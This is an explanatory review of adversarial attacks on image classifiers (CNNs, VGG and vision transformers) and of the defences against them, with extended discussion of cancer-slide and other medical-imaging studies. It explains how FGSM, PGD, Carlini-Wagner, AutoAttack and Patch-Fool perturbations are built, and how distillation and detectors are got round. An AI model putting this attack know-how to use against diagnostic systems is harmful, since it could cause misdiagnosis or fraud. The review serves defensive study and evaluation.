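# Adversarial robustness of convolutional networks, VGG and vision transformers under different defences, and what it means for medical imaging

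## The networks, attacks and defences being compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The label might be a breed of dog, a handwritten digit or, in a hospital, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Almost all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (the parameters, or weights) are learned from labelled images. They can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on adversarial examples, which are pictures that someone has slightly altered on purpose. The change is often too small for a person to detect. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), Szegedy and colleagues first noticed the effect in image classifiers.

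Researchers disagree about what determines how well a classifier withstands such an attack. Some credit the architecture, meaning the layout of the network, others credit training and defence, and some hold that a defence works only when it suits the architecture. This is hard to settle because comparisons between networks rarely change one thing at a time. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared a convolutional network of about 25 million parameters with a transformer of about 86 million, and had trained the two on different data and for different lengths of time. The answer matters in medicine, where the possible harms of an attack include misdiagnosis and insurance fraud, according to Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*.

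### From pixels to a class

A colour image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). A plain convolutional network, or CNN, starts by sliding small filters across this grid. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds the products to get one output number. The outputs from all positions form a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Because the filter uses the same weights everywhere, an edge that moves ten pixels to the right produces the same response, also shifted ten pixels to the right.

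An activation function then makes the result nonlinear, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Pooling shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, describe convolution as picking out edges and textures, and pooling as reducing computation while keeping the essential information. After several rounds of these steps, one or more fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, produce the logits, z, which are the scores for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the class with the largest value is the network's prediction.

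VGG-16 is a deep version of this design. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used 3×3 filters throughout and tested how much depth alone improved accuracy. A 224×224 image passes through 13 convolutional layers, each followed by ReLU. Five pooling steps halve the grid from 224 to 7 pixels a side, while the number of feature maps rises from 64 to 512. Three stacked 3×3 layers cover the same patch as one 7×7 filter, but use 27 weights for every 49 in the larger filter. The final 7×7×512 block goes into three fully connected layers, the last of which has one output for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the standard photograph collection. The first fully connected layer joins 25,088 inputs to 4,096 outputs, and so holds about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters.

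Simply adding more layers stopped helping soon afterwards. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors on ImageNet than one of 18 layers (28.5% against 27.9%), and it did worse on its own training images too, so overfitting was not the cause. Their remedy was the skip connection. A block of layers computes a correction F(x), and the network adds the block's input back on:

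y = F(x) + x

If a block does not improve the result, training can push F towards zero so that the block's input passes through unchanged. With these shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%.

ResNet-50, the version most common in robustness studies, starts with a 7×7 filter that moves two pixels at a time, followed by one pooling step. It then has sixteen blocks, in four stages of three, four, six and three. Each block has a 1×1 layer that reduces the number of feature maps, a 3×3 layer that combines neighbouring positions and a 1×1 layer that increases the number of maps again. Batch normalisation, which rescales each map to a steady mean and spread, follows every convolution. After the last block, the network averages each of its 2,048 maps to a single number and feeds the averages to one fully connected layer. ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, in large part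 because it lacks VGG's huge fully connected layers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 ("B" for the base size, "16" for the patch width) cuts a 224×224 image into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels. Each square contains 16×16×3 = 768 numbers, and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of length 768, the patch embedding. This is the same arithmetic as applying 16×16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time. The network adds a learned position vector to each patch embedding to record the patch's place in the image, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

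Twelve identical layers then process the 197 vectors. Each layer begins with self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value from every vector. It compares each vector's query with all the keys by dot products, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. The vector's new content is the weighted sum of all the values. Each layer runs twelve of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. A two-layer network with 3,072 hidden units then processes each vector separately. After the twelfth layer, a linear classifier uses only the class token to produce the logits.

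| Network | How information moves across the image | Skip connections | Activation | Normalisation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3×3 filters and pooling | No | ReLU | None | 138 million |
| ResNet-50 | One 7×7 filter, then 3×3 filters | Yes | ReLU | Batch | About 25 million |
| ViT-B/16 | Self-attention among all patches | Yes | GELU | Layer | 86 million |

Each output of VGG's first layer depends on nine neighbouring pixels, and only deeper layers draw on a wider area. In a vision transformer, any patch can influence any other from the first layer on. VGG is the only one of these networks without skip connections. The networks also differ in their activation functions, which matters for adversarial training. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, whereas GELU, which multiplies its input by the normal cumulative probability of that input, has nearly the same shape but is smooth.

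Pre-training is the easiest difference to overlook. A CNN is designed to process neighbouring pixels together and apply the same filters at every position, while a transformer must learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, without strong regularisation, their transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images, a large ViT reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for a large ResNet with the same pre-training. Hospital datasets are far smaller, so a vision transformer in a medical study usually starts with weights learned from a large photograph collection. If the model it is compared with had different pre-training, or none, the results may reflect that difference as well as the architectures.

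### The attacker's problem

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the definition that most of the field works with. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly as y. An adversarial example is an image x + δ that the network puts in any other class, where the size of the change δ is at most ε and every pixel stays within its legal range. To find one, the attacker looks for the permitted change that makes the network's loss as large as possible:

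maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is small when the network gives the right class a high probability. The loss is a proxy for the attacker's goal, a wrong label, because a high loss does not always produce one. The size limit ε is also a proxy, for the condition that a human would still give the same answer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) includes this condition in its definition, which requires the network's answer to change while a human annotator's stays the same. No formula can check the human's answer, so researchers choose an ε small enough to assume it stays the same.

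That ε is the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.0039. A budget of 4/255 (about 0.0157), common in work on ImageNet, lets every value move by up to four steps. A budget of 0.0015 is about 0.38/255, less than half a step. Saving an image altered this little as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds each value to the nearest step, which restores the original picture. Attacks that small work only if the attacker can feed numbers straight into the network or the file format keeps finer steps, as many radiology formats do.

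Perturbation budgets (ε) from different studies can be compared only if they use the same scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) report ε = 0.007 for their best-known image, measured on the input scale of the network they attacked, where 0.007 corresponds to one step of an 8-bit file. A study that divides all pixels by a standard deviation of 0.25 and then applies ε = 0.03 allows a change of 0.0075 on the original pixel scale.

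The size of δ also depends on the norm used to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows large changes to a few values or small changes to all of them. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values. Moving all of them by 4/255 gives an L∞ size of 0.0157 and an L2 size of about 6.1, whereas changing one value from 0 to 1 gives 1.0 on both. A budget of 0.5 therefore allows very different attacks under L2 and L∞. Carlini and Wagner also use L0, the number of altered pixels, and acknowledge that none of these norms measures human perception perfectly.

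### FGSM, PGD and the stronger tests

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, solves the attacker's problem in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction in which the loss rises, and then moves each pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attack can be worked through by hand on an image with three pixels. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4 and labels the image "abnormal" when s is positive. The image x = (0.60, 0.40, 0.50) has a score of 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so it is labelled "abnormal", which we assume is correct. The logistic function converts this score to a probability of 0.525. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is −(1 − 0.525) times the weights (2, −3, 1), or about (−0.95,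 +1.42, −0.48), and its signs are (−, +, −). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.05 in the direction of its sign gives the attacked image (0.55, 0.45, 0.45). Its score is 1.10 − 1.35 + 0.45 − 0.4 = −0.2, which lowers the probability of "abnormal" to 0.45 and changes the label.

The score fell by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.05 × 6 = 0.3. FGSM is exact for a linear model, so no other change within the budget could have lowered the score further. The smallest budget that brings this image to the boundary is 0.1/6, or about 0.0167, so an attack at 4/255 would narrowly fail and one at 5/255 would succeed.

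Real images are much easier to attack because the small effects of changing each pixel add up. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by up to ε can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays the same. With 150,528 inputs, weights of only 0.01 and a budget of ε = 4/255, the score can move by about 24. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move it by about 0.06. This is why a classifier can be quite stable under ordinary noise but fail under a deliberate change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

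In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, though, and one long stride can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε, and in practice also any value outside the range 0 to 1. The attack can start from a random point inside the budget and restart from several such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

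Running PGD still requires choices, and poor ones make a network look safer than it is. Croce and Hein blame the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. A fixed step size can leave the search stuck at a mediocre point however many steps follow. With the cross-entropy loss, a network can give the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. When gradients become useless like this but adversarial examples still exist, the effect is called gradient masking.

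AutoAttack is their answer, a bundle of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of a self-adjusting PGD, which begins with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. One of these versions uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built from differences between logits,

−(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where max z_i is the highest logit among the wrong classes and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated logits cannot hide the gradient. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and works by up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as withstood only if all four fail on it. The formula has a consequence for medicine that is easy to miss. A two-class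 classifier has no third logit, so the loss is undefined for "pneumonia or not", and a tester has to replace that component before claiming to have run AutoAttack.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the question round. PGD fixes the budget and asks whether an error exists within it. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. In the L2 version the attack minimises

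‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f stays positive until the logit of the target class overtakes all the others, and a search over the constant c balances a small change against a successful one. What comes out is a distance for each image. A success rate for this attack therefore means little without the distances beside it, since with no limit on the change nearly every image will fall eventually.

All of this assumes an attacker who can compute gradients. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute them exactly. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. Zarras et al. divide black-box methods by what the attacker gets back. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate gradients from many slightly different queries. If it returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image the model already misclassifies and reduce its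 difference from the original image step by step. An attacker who cannot query the model trains a substitute on similar data, attacks that, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example built on one network to fool another. Mądry and colleagues treat transfer as a weaker threat than a white-box attack, so resistance to transfer is little evidence of resistance to white-box attacks. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which pre-trained network the builders started from and how they prepared the images.

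### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of test images the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attack success rate often differs from 100% minus robust accuracy because studies count successes differently. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack causes errors on 540 of those. Robust accuracy is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. The attack success rate is 60% if the study counts only images the network classified correctly before the attack, and 64% if it counts every wrong answer after the attack. The gap between these two success rates widens for a weak classifier. Carlini and Wagner point out that when a classifier is right 80% of the time, the easiest attack on the other 20% of images is to leave them unchanged.

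Both numbers depend on the attack as much as on the network. A weak attack can miss adversarial examples that a stronger one would find, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and establishing a lower bound requires a mathematical proof.

Medical studies often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) instead. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. It requires no cut-off between "ill" and "well", which suits clinical work, where the cut-off varies with the purpose. Under attack, AUROC can fall below 0.5, because the attacker can lower the scores of diseased cases and raise those of healthy ones until the ranking reverses. Papers on detecting attacks also use AUROC to measure how well a detector separates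 attacked images from clean ones. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.95 on that task even when the attack has made the diagnostic network's predictions useless.

### How each family of defences works

Adversarial training changes the weights by practising on attacks. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem inside a problem:

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, with E standing for the average over the training data. In practice, the programmer takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current network, updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels, and repeats with the next batch. Ten PGD steps add ten passes through the network to each update, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. In the three-pixel example with ε = 0.05,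 an image of the abnormal class is safe only if its score exceeds 0.3, so training has to raise the scores or shrink the weights. The protection is specific to the norm and budget used in training. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, which is one reason to consider size when comparing two architectures.

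Defensive distillation is meant to smooth the network instead. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes the procedure. The builder trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities for each training image in place of the hard labels. The second network is then used at temperature 1. With two classes and T = 100, the logits must differ by about 294 to give a probability of 95% in training. At temperature 1, the same difference gives the other class a probability of around 10⁻¹²⁸, which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient also becomes zero. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made their attack work again by scaling the logits back down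 and making two other small changes.

Input preprocessing cleans the image before it reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. This step may be a fixed operation, such as JPEG compression, blurring or rounding to fewer grey levels, or a small network. Dong and colleagues write the aim as a weighted sum of two losses, one on attacked images and one on unattacked images, both computed after preprocessing. A hospital could add such a step to a product that it cannot retrain. But Dong and colleagues warn that the diagnostically important part of a medical image may occupy only a few pixels, and a filter that removes a faint perturbation may also remove a faint lesion.

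Purification with a diffusion model is a more elaborate kind of cleaning. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in small steps until a plausible image remains. The defender adds enough random noise to the incoming image to mask the attacker's pattern, has the model remove the noise, and passes the result to the classifier. Too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, while too much makes the model fill in details from what it learned in training, which could replace a tumour in a scan with healthy tissue.

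Detection defences try to identify attacked images rather than classify them correctly. The detector is usually a second classifier trained on clean and attacked examples to tell the two apart. Some detectors examine the image, and others examine the activations inside the diagnostic network. When the detector flags an image, the system can withhold its answer and pass the case to a person. False alarms take up staff time, and an attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change to the image that fools both networks at once.

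Ensembles combine several networks by averaging their probabilities or by majority vote. They are meant to resist perturbations tuned to a single network, but this works only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. Adversarial examples made for one member can also transfer to the others. Some ensembles mix a CNN with a vision transformer to try to make the members less alike. An attacker with full knowledge of the ensemble does not need to rely on transfer and can run PGD on the averaged output as if the ensemble were one large network.

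Randomised smoothing differs from the others in that it comes with a proof, and Croce and Hein class it among the provable defences. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p be a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy copies that get this answer. If p is above one half, no change with an L2 size below

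R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. The reason is that a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud still falls where it fell before. The proof makes no assumption about the network inside and covers every attack of that size, including ones nobody has invented. It is still a statistical guarantee, because p comes from a sample, and it costs thousands of classifications per image.

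With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. If an attacker can change every value of a 224×224 colour image, this L2 radius guarantees safety only for changes of up to about 0.0015 per value, roughly a tenth of the 4/255 budget common on ImageNet. More noise enlarges the radius for a given p, but p tends to fall because the network has to classify noisier images.

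## The view that architecture gives protection

Every defence described so far adds something to an ordinary classifier, such as longer training, a filter or a second network. On the architectural view, some of these additions are unnecessary because certain architectures, especially the vision transformer, resist small perturbations after ordinary training. The idea dates from 2021, soon after vision transformers appeared. A year later, a study of cancer slides applied it to medicine and recommended transformers over convolutional networks for clinical use.

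### The first comparisons on photographs

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, attacked publicly available networks on 1,000 ImageNet images each, without adding any defence. The table gives some of their results under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget. Swin is a transformer that restricts self-attention to small windows of the image, and ConvNeXt is a CNN that borrows several design features from transformers.

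| Network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one 8-bit step, the plain vision transformers kept two to three times the accuracy of VGG-16, which did about as well as the much newer ConvNeXt. At 0.003 the transformers' lead shrank to around five points, and at 0.01, or two and a half steps, every network failed.

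Swin complicates this claim because it is a transformer but did worse than VGG-16. Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern in other hybrids, where modules that help a transformer pick up local detail raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Any protection from the architecture therefore seems to come from global self-attention on raw patches. Training also had a large effect. A ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly, kept 59.8% at ε = 0.001. That is 20 points more than the standard ViT-B/16, a gain almost as large as the 23-point gap between the standard model and VGG-16.

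Shao and colleagues tested whether the transformers were more robust only because they had seen more data. Two CNNs pre-trained on 100 million and 940 million images kept only 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy at ε = 0.001, less than the ResNet-50 without such pre-training. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) included a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone. Under 20-step PGD at 0.3/255, this model misclassified 68.3% of images, compared with 63.6% for the pre-trained version and 86.3% for ResNet-50. At 1/255, all three misclassified more than 96%.

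Benz and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack, a black-box method that needs only the predicted label. On 100 images, it needed an average L2 change of 3.98 to fool ViT-B/16 and 1.74 to fool ResNet-50. Gradient masking cannot explain this result, because the attack does not use gradients. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, reported the same ranking on 1,000 images that all their networks had classified correctly. Their CNNs were ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50 and VGG-16, which lacked the extra pre-training that their plain transformers had.

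Shao and colleagues also compared certified robustness, using randomised smoothing with σ = 0.25 and a trained denoiser in front of each classifier. At an L2 radius of 0.5, they certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 26.8% for ResNet-50 and 19.6% for VGG-16. But the denoiser was harder to train for the ResNets. With the denoiser, ViT-S/16 classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and ResNet-50 only 47.8%, so part of the gap in certified robustness reflects how well each combination handles random noise.

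None of these studies isolated the effect of architecture. Benz and colleagues conceded that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". Bai and colleagues matched model size and training and found no advantage for transformers against such attacks. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, judge that the early claims often rested on unfair comparisons. Ou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AMGAA*, still call the question controversial.

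### Kidney and stomach cancer slides

The most influential medical evidence for the architectural view comes from Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*. They trained classifiers for two tasks that pathologists perform on stained tissue. The first was sorting kidney cancers into clear cell, chromophobe and papillary subtypes, with 897 patients for training and 249 from Aachen for testing. The second was separating intestinal from diffuse stomach cancer, with 191 for training and 249 from Bern for testing. Both test sets came from hospitals that contributed no training data, which is a stricter check than many medical studies make.

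A whole slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the researchers cut each one into tiles of 512×512 pixels and drew 100 at random. They labelled each training tile with its slide's diagnosis and averaged the tile scores to get the slide's final score. They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer (ViT) and repeated each experiment five times. Without an attack, the two networks performed about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.960 for ResNet and 0.958 for ViT on kidney cancer, and 0.782 and 0.768 on stomach cancer.

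They then attacked the test images with white-box PGD at three budgets. They also trained a second set of networks adversarially, using PGD at the largest budget. The kidney results were as follows.

| Training | Network | No attack | ε = 0.00025 | ε = 0.00075 | ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Ordinary | ViT | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
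| Adversarial | ResNet | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Adversarial | ViT | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

After ordinary training, ResNet was worse than chance at the largest attack budget, while ViT was still a usable classifier. The p-values for the difference were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01 from the smallest budget to the largest, without correction for multiple tests. On stomach cancer, ResNet did even worse. Its AUROC fell to 0.380, 0.029 and 0.000, the last of which means that it ranked the two classes in exactly the wrong order. ViT was again significantly more robust, with p-values of 0.01 or less.

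The results in the lower half of the table fit the architectural view less well. Adversarially trained ResNet had a higher AUROC than both adversarially trained and ordinary ViT at every attack budget. For stomach cancer, the results were mixed. Adversarially trained ResNet was ahead of adversarially trained ViT at the smallest budget (0.731 against 0.724), but ViT was ahead at the two larger ones (0.699 against 0.679, and 0.657 against 0.595). Dual batch normalisation, a variant of adversarial training that keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, did not improve on ordinary adversarial training for ResNet.

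To see whether the result depended on PGD, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran six attacks on 450 kidney tiles and counted how often the prediction changed. They added a third network, BiT, a ResNet variant with more parameters and more pre-training data, to test whether size or data could account for ViT's lead. These are the attack success rates on networks with ordinary training:

| Attack | ResNet, ε = 0.0015 | BiT, ε = 0.0015 | ViT, ε = 0.0015 | ResNet, ε = 0.1 | BiT, ε = 0.1 | ViT, ε = 0.1 |
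|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.0% | 46.0% | 12.9% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 55.1% |
| PGD | 50.2% | 45.6% | 14.4% | 64.0% | 63.3% | 60.9% |
| Square Attack | 24.0% | 15.8% | 3.1% | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |
| FAB | 44.4% | 56.4% | 12.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
| AutoAttack | 48.7% | 56.9% | 13.3% | 54.9% | 58.0% | 55.8% |

The sixth attack, AdvDrop, removes fine detail from the image instead of adding noise, and its strength is not measured on the ε scale. ViT's lead was smallest against this attack. At its lowest setting, AdvDrop succeeded on 61.6% of tiles against ViT and 68.7% against ResNet.

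BiT was no more robust than ResNet overall. It did slightly better under PGD and clearly better under Square Attack, but worse under FAB and AutoAttack. ViT's lead under small perturbations therefore probably did not come from size or pre-training data alone. However, BiT is only one control network, and other differences in how the models were built and trained could still explain the lead.

At ε = 0.1, the attack success rates are almost the same for all three networks and well below 100%, probably because of how successes were counted. Square Attack and AutoAttack had exactly the same success rate on each network, which would happen if both skipped the tiles that the network had already misclassified and succeeded on all the others. If so, no network had any robustness left at ε = 0.1.

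Adversarial training sharply reduced the rates for ResNet and ViT. Under PGD at ε = 0.0015, they fell to 6.7% for ResNet and 3.8% for ViT, so the trained ViT did better on this measure, although its AUROC under the same attack was lower than ResNet's. At the smallest budget, the rate was 0.7% for ResNet and 0.9% for ViT, a difference of about one tile.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded from these results that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on ViTs, which they called "orders of magnitude more robust". Their own results support a more modest claim, since the five attacks that use ε succeeded between about 3.5 and 10 times as often against ResNet as against ViT at the three small budgets. They preferred a transformer to a defended ResNet because adversarial training requires knowing in advance which attack to expect. This fits the results for AdvDrop, which at its middle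 setting succeeded more often against the adversarially trained ResNet (75.8%) than against the ordinary one (67.6%), but not those for the other attacks. Training on PGD alone also cut the success rates of FGSM, Square Attack, FAB and AutoAttack against ResNet to below 7% at ε = 0.0015.

### Why a transformer might be harder to fool

The simplest explanation is the size of the input gradient. As with the weights in the three-pixel example, the most that a small perturbation can raise the loss is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. If one network's gradients are six times smaller than another's, the attacker needs about six times the ε to raise the loss by the same amount. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found consistently smaller gradients in ViT than in ResNet. Their attack success rates fit this explanation well, since PGD succeeded on 14.4% of tiles against ResNet at ε =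 0.00025 but needed six times that ε, 0.0015, to reach the same rate against ViT.

This account predicts that the architecture delays successful attacks but does not prevent them, which is consistent with the results at ε = 0.1. Small gradients are also ambiguous evidence, because they can indicate gradient masking. The results for the gradient-free Square Attack suggest that masking does not fully explain the robustness on the kidney slides.

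A more popular explanation is that CNNs rely more on high frequencies than vision transformers do. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. Gradient attacks on pixels tend to produce fine, noisy patterns, which would hurt CNNs more if this explanation is right. Shao and colleagues tested it by generating PGD perturbations, removing either their high or their low frequencies, and adding the rest to the image. As they raised ε from 0.001 to 0.01, the high-frequency part lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 47.7% to 3.3%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.3% to 33.4%. The low-frequency part lowered both networks' accuracy by about 16 points.

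When Benz and colleagues removed high frequencies from clean images, the accuracy of the CNNs fell faster than that of the transformers. Removing low frequencies reduced the transformers' accuracy most. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that JPEG compression and local smoothing of the inputs, which mainly reduce high frequencies, did little to protect plain transformers from attack. This is indirect evidence that the damaging part of the perturbation lies at lower frequencies.

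There is therefore good evidence that CNNs and ViTs use different frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) also links attacks on CNNs to middle and high frequencies, and attacks on ViTs to low and middle ones. This difference does not by itself show that transformers are safer. Shao and colleagues filtered their perturbations only after PGD had finished, so the low-frequency part was left over from an attack on the full spectrum. An attacker who optimised the low-frequency part directly could do more damage.

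Benz and colleagues also suggested that CNNs are less robust because they apply the same filters across the whole image. They trained three small networks to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one, using a single image of each. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed an L2 change of 12.6 to fool the CNN, 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The perturbation for the CNN repeated the stripe across the whole image, because the CNN responds to a stripe wherever it appears. The experiment used only two images, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it, and they call the link vague.

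The third explanation is based on the network's internal activations. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reduced the activations of a deep layer to two dimensions, then measured how far tiles lay from the centre of their own class and how far apart the class centres were. On clean images, ViT's classes were tighter and more widely separated than ResNet's, and they stayed more separate under attack. Attacks also visibly changed the maps of which image regions influenced each prediction for ResNet, but hardly at all for ViT. The separation on clean images is the more informative finding, because stable clusters and maps under attack may only reflect the attack's failure.

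*Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, a 2025 case study in medical imaging, gives reason to doubt that wide separation between classes protects much. The study used gradient-based optimisation on several medical models and datasets to change images imperceptibly until their internal representations matched those of entirely different images. Classes can therefore look well separated for ordinary images even though a small change to the pixels can move an image's representation from one class to another.

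### Larger budgets and different attacks

The largest of the three main budgets in the pathology study, 0.0015, is about a tenth of the 4/255 common on ImageNet, and the smallest is about a sixtieth. At all three, rounding in an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase the attack.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues defended their use of smaller perturbations by arguing that those of 0.1 are at the threshold of human perception and so matter less in practice. They had measured this threshold by showing a physician three tiles at 50 attack strengths each. It was 0.19 for noise generated on ResNet and 0.13 for noise generated on ViT, both above 0.1. By this small test, an attacker could use a budget of 0.1 without being noticed, which is more than 60 times the study's largest main budget of 0.0015. The study published no results between those two budgets, a range that includes the standard 4/255. On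 ImageNet, Shao and colleagues had already found no robustness at 0.01.

The ranking of architectures also differs across medical datasets. *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that an undefended ViT was less accurate under attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on skin images.

The shape of a perturbation matters as much as its size. *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that exploits the transformer's attention mechanism. The attack finds the patch that receives the most attention from the others in the fifth layer, then changes that patch's pixels without any limit. It optimises these changes to raise both the classification loss and the attention that the other patches give to the altered one. One patch out of 196, about half a percent of the image, can therefore influence everything the network computes.

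Fu and colleagues compared ResNets with DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone, using 2,500 ImageNet images. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.001, DeiT-S's accuracy was 18.7 points higher than ResNet-50's. But when they attacked a single patch, DeiT-S kept 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. Choosing the patch at random left DeiT-S with 7.4%. Attacking two patches reduced accuracy to 0.2% for DeiT-S and 6.7% for ResNet-50.

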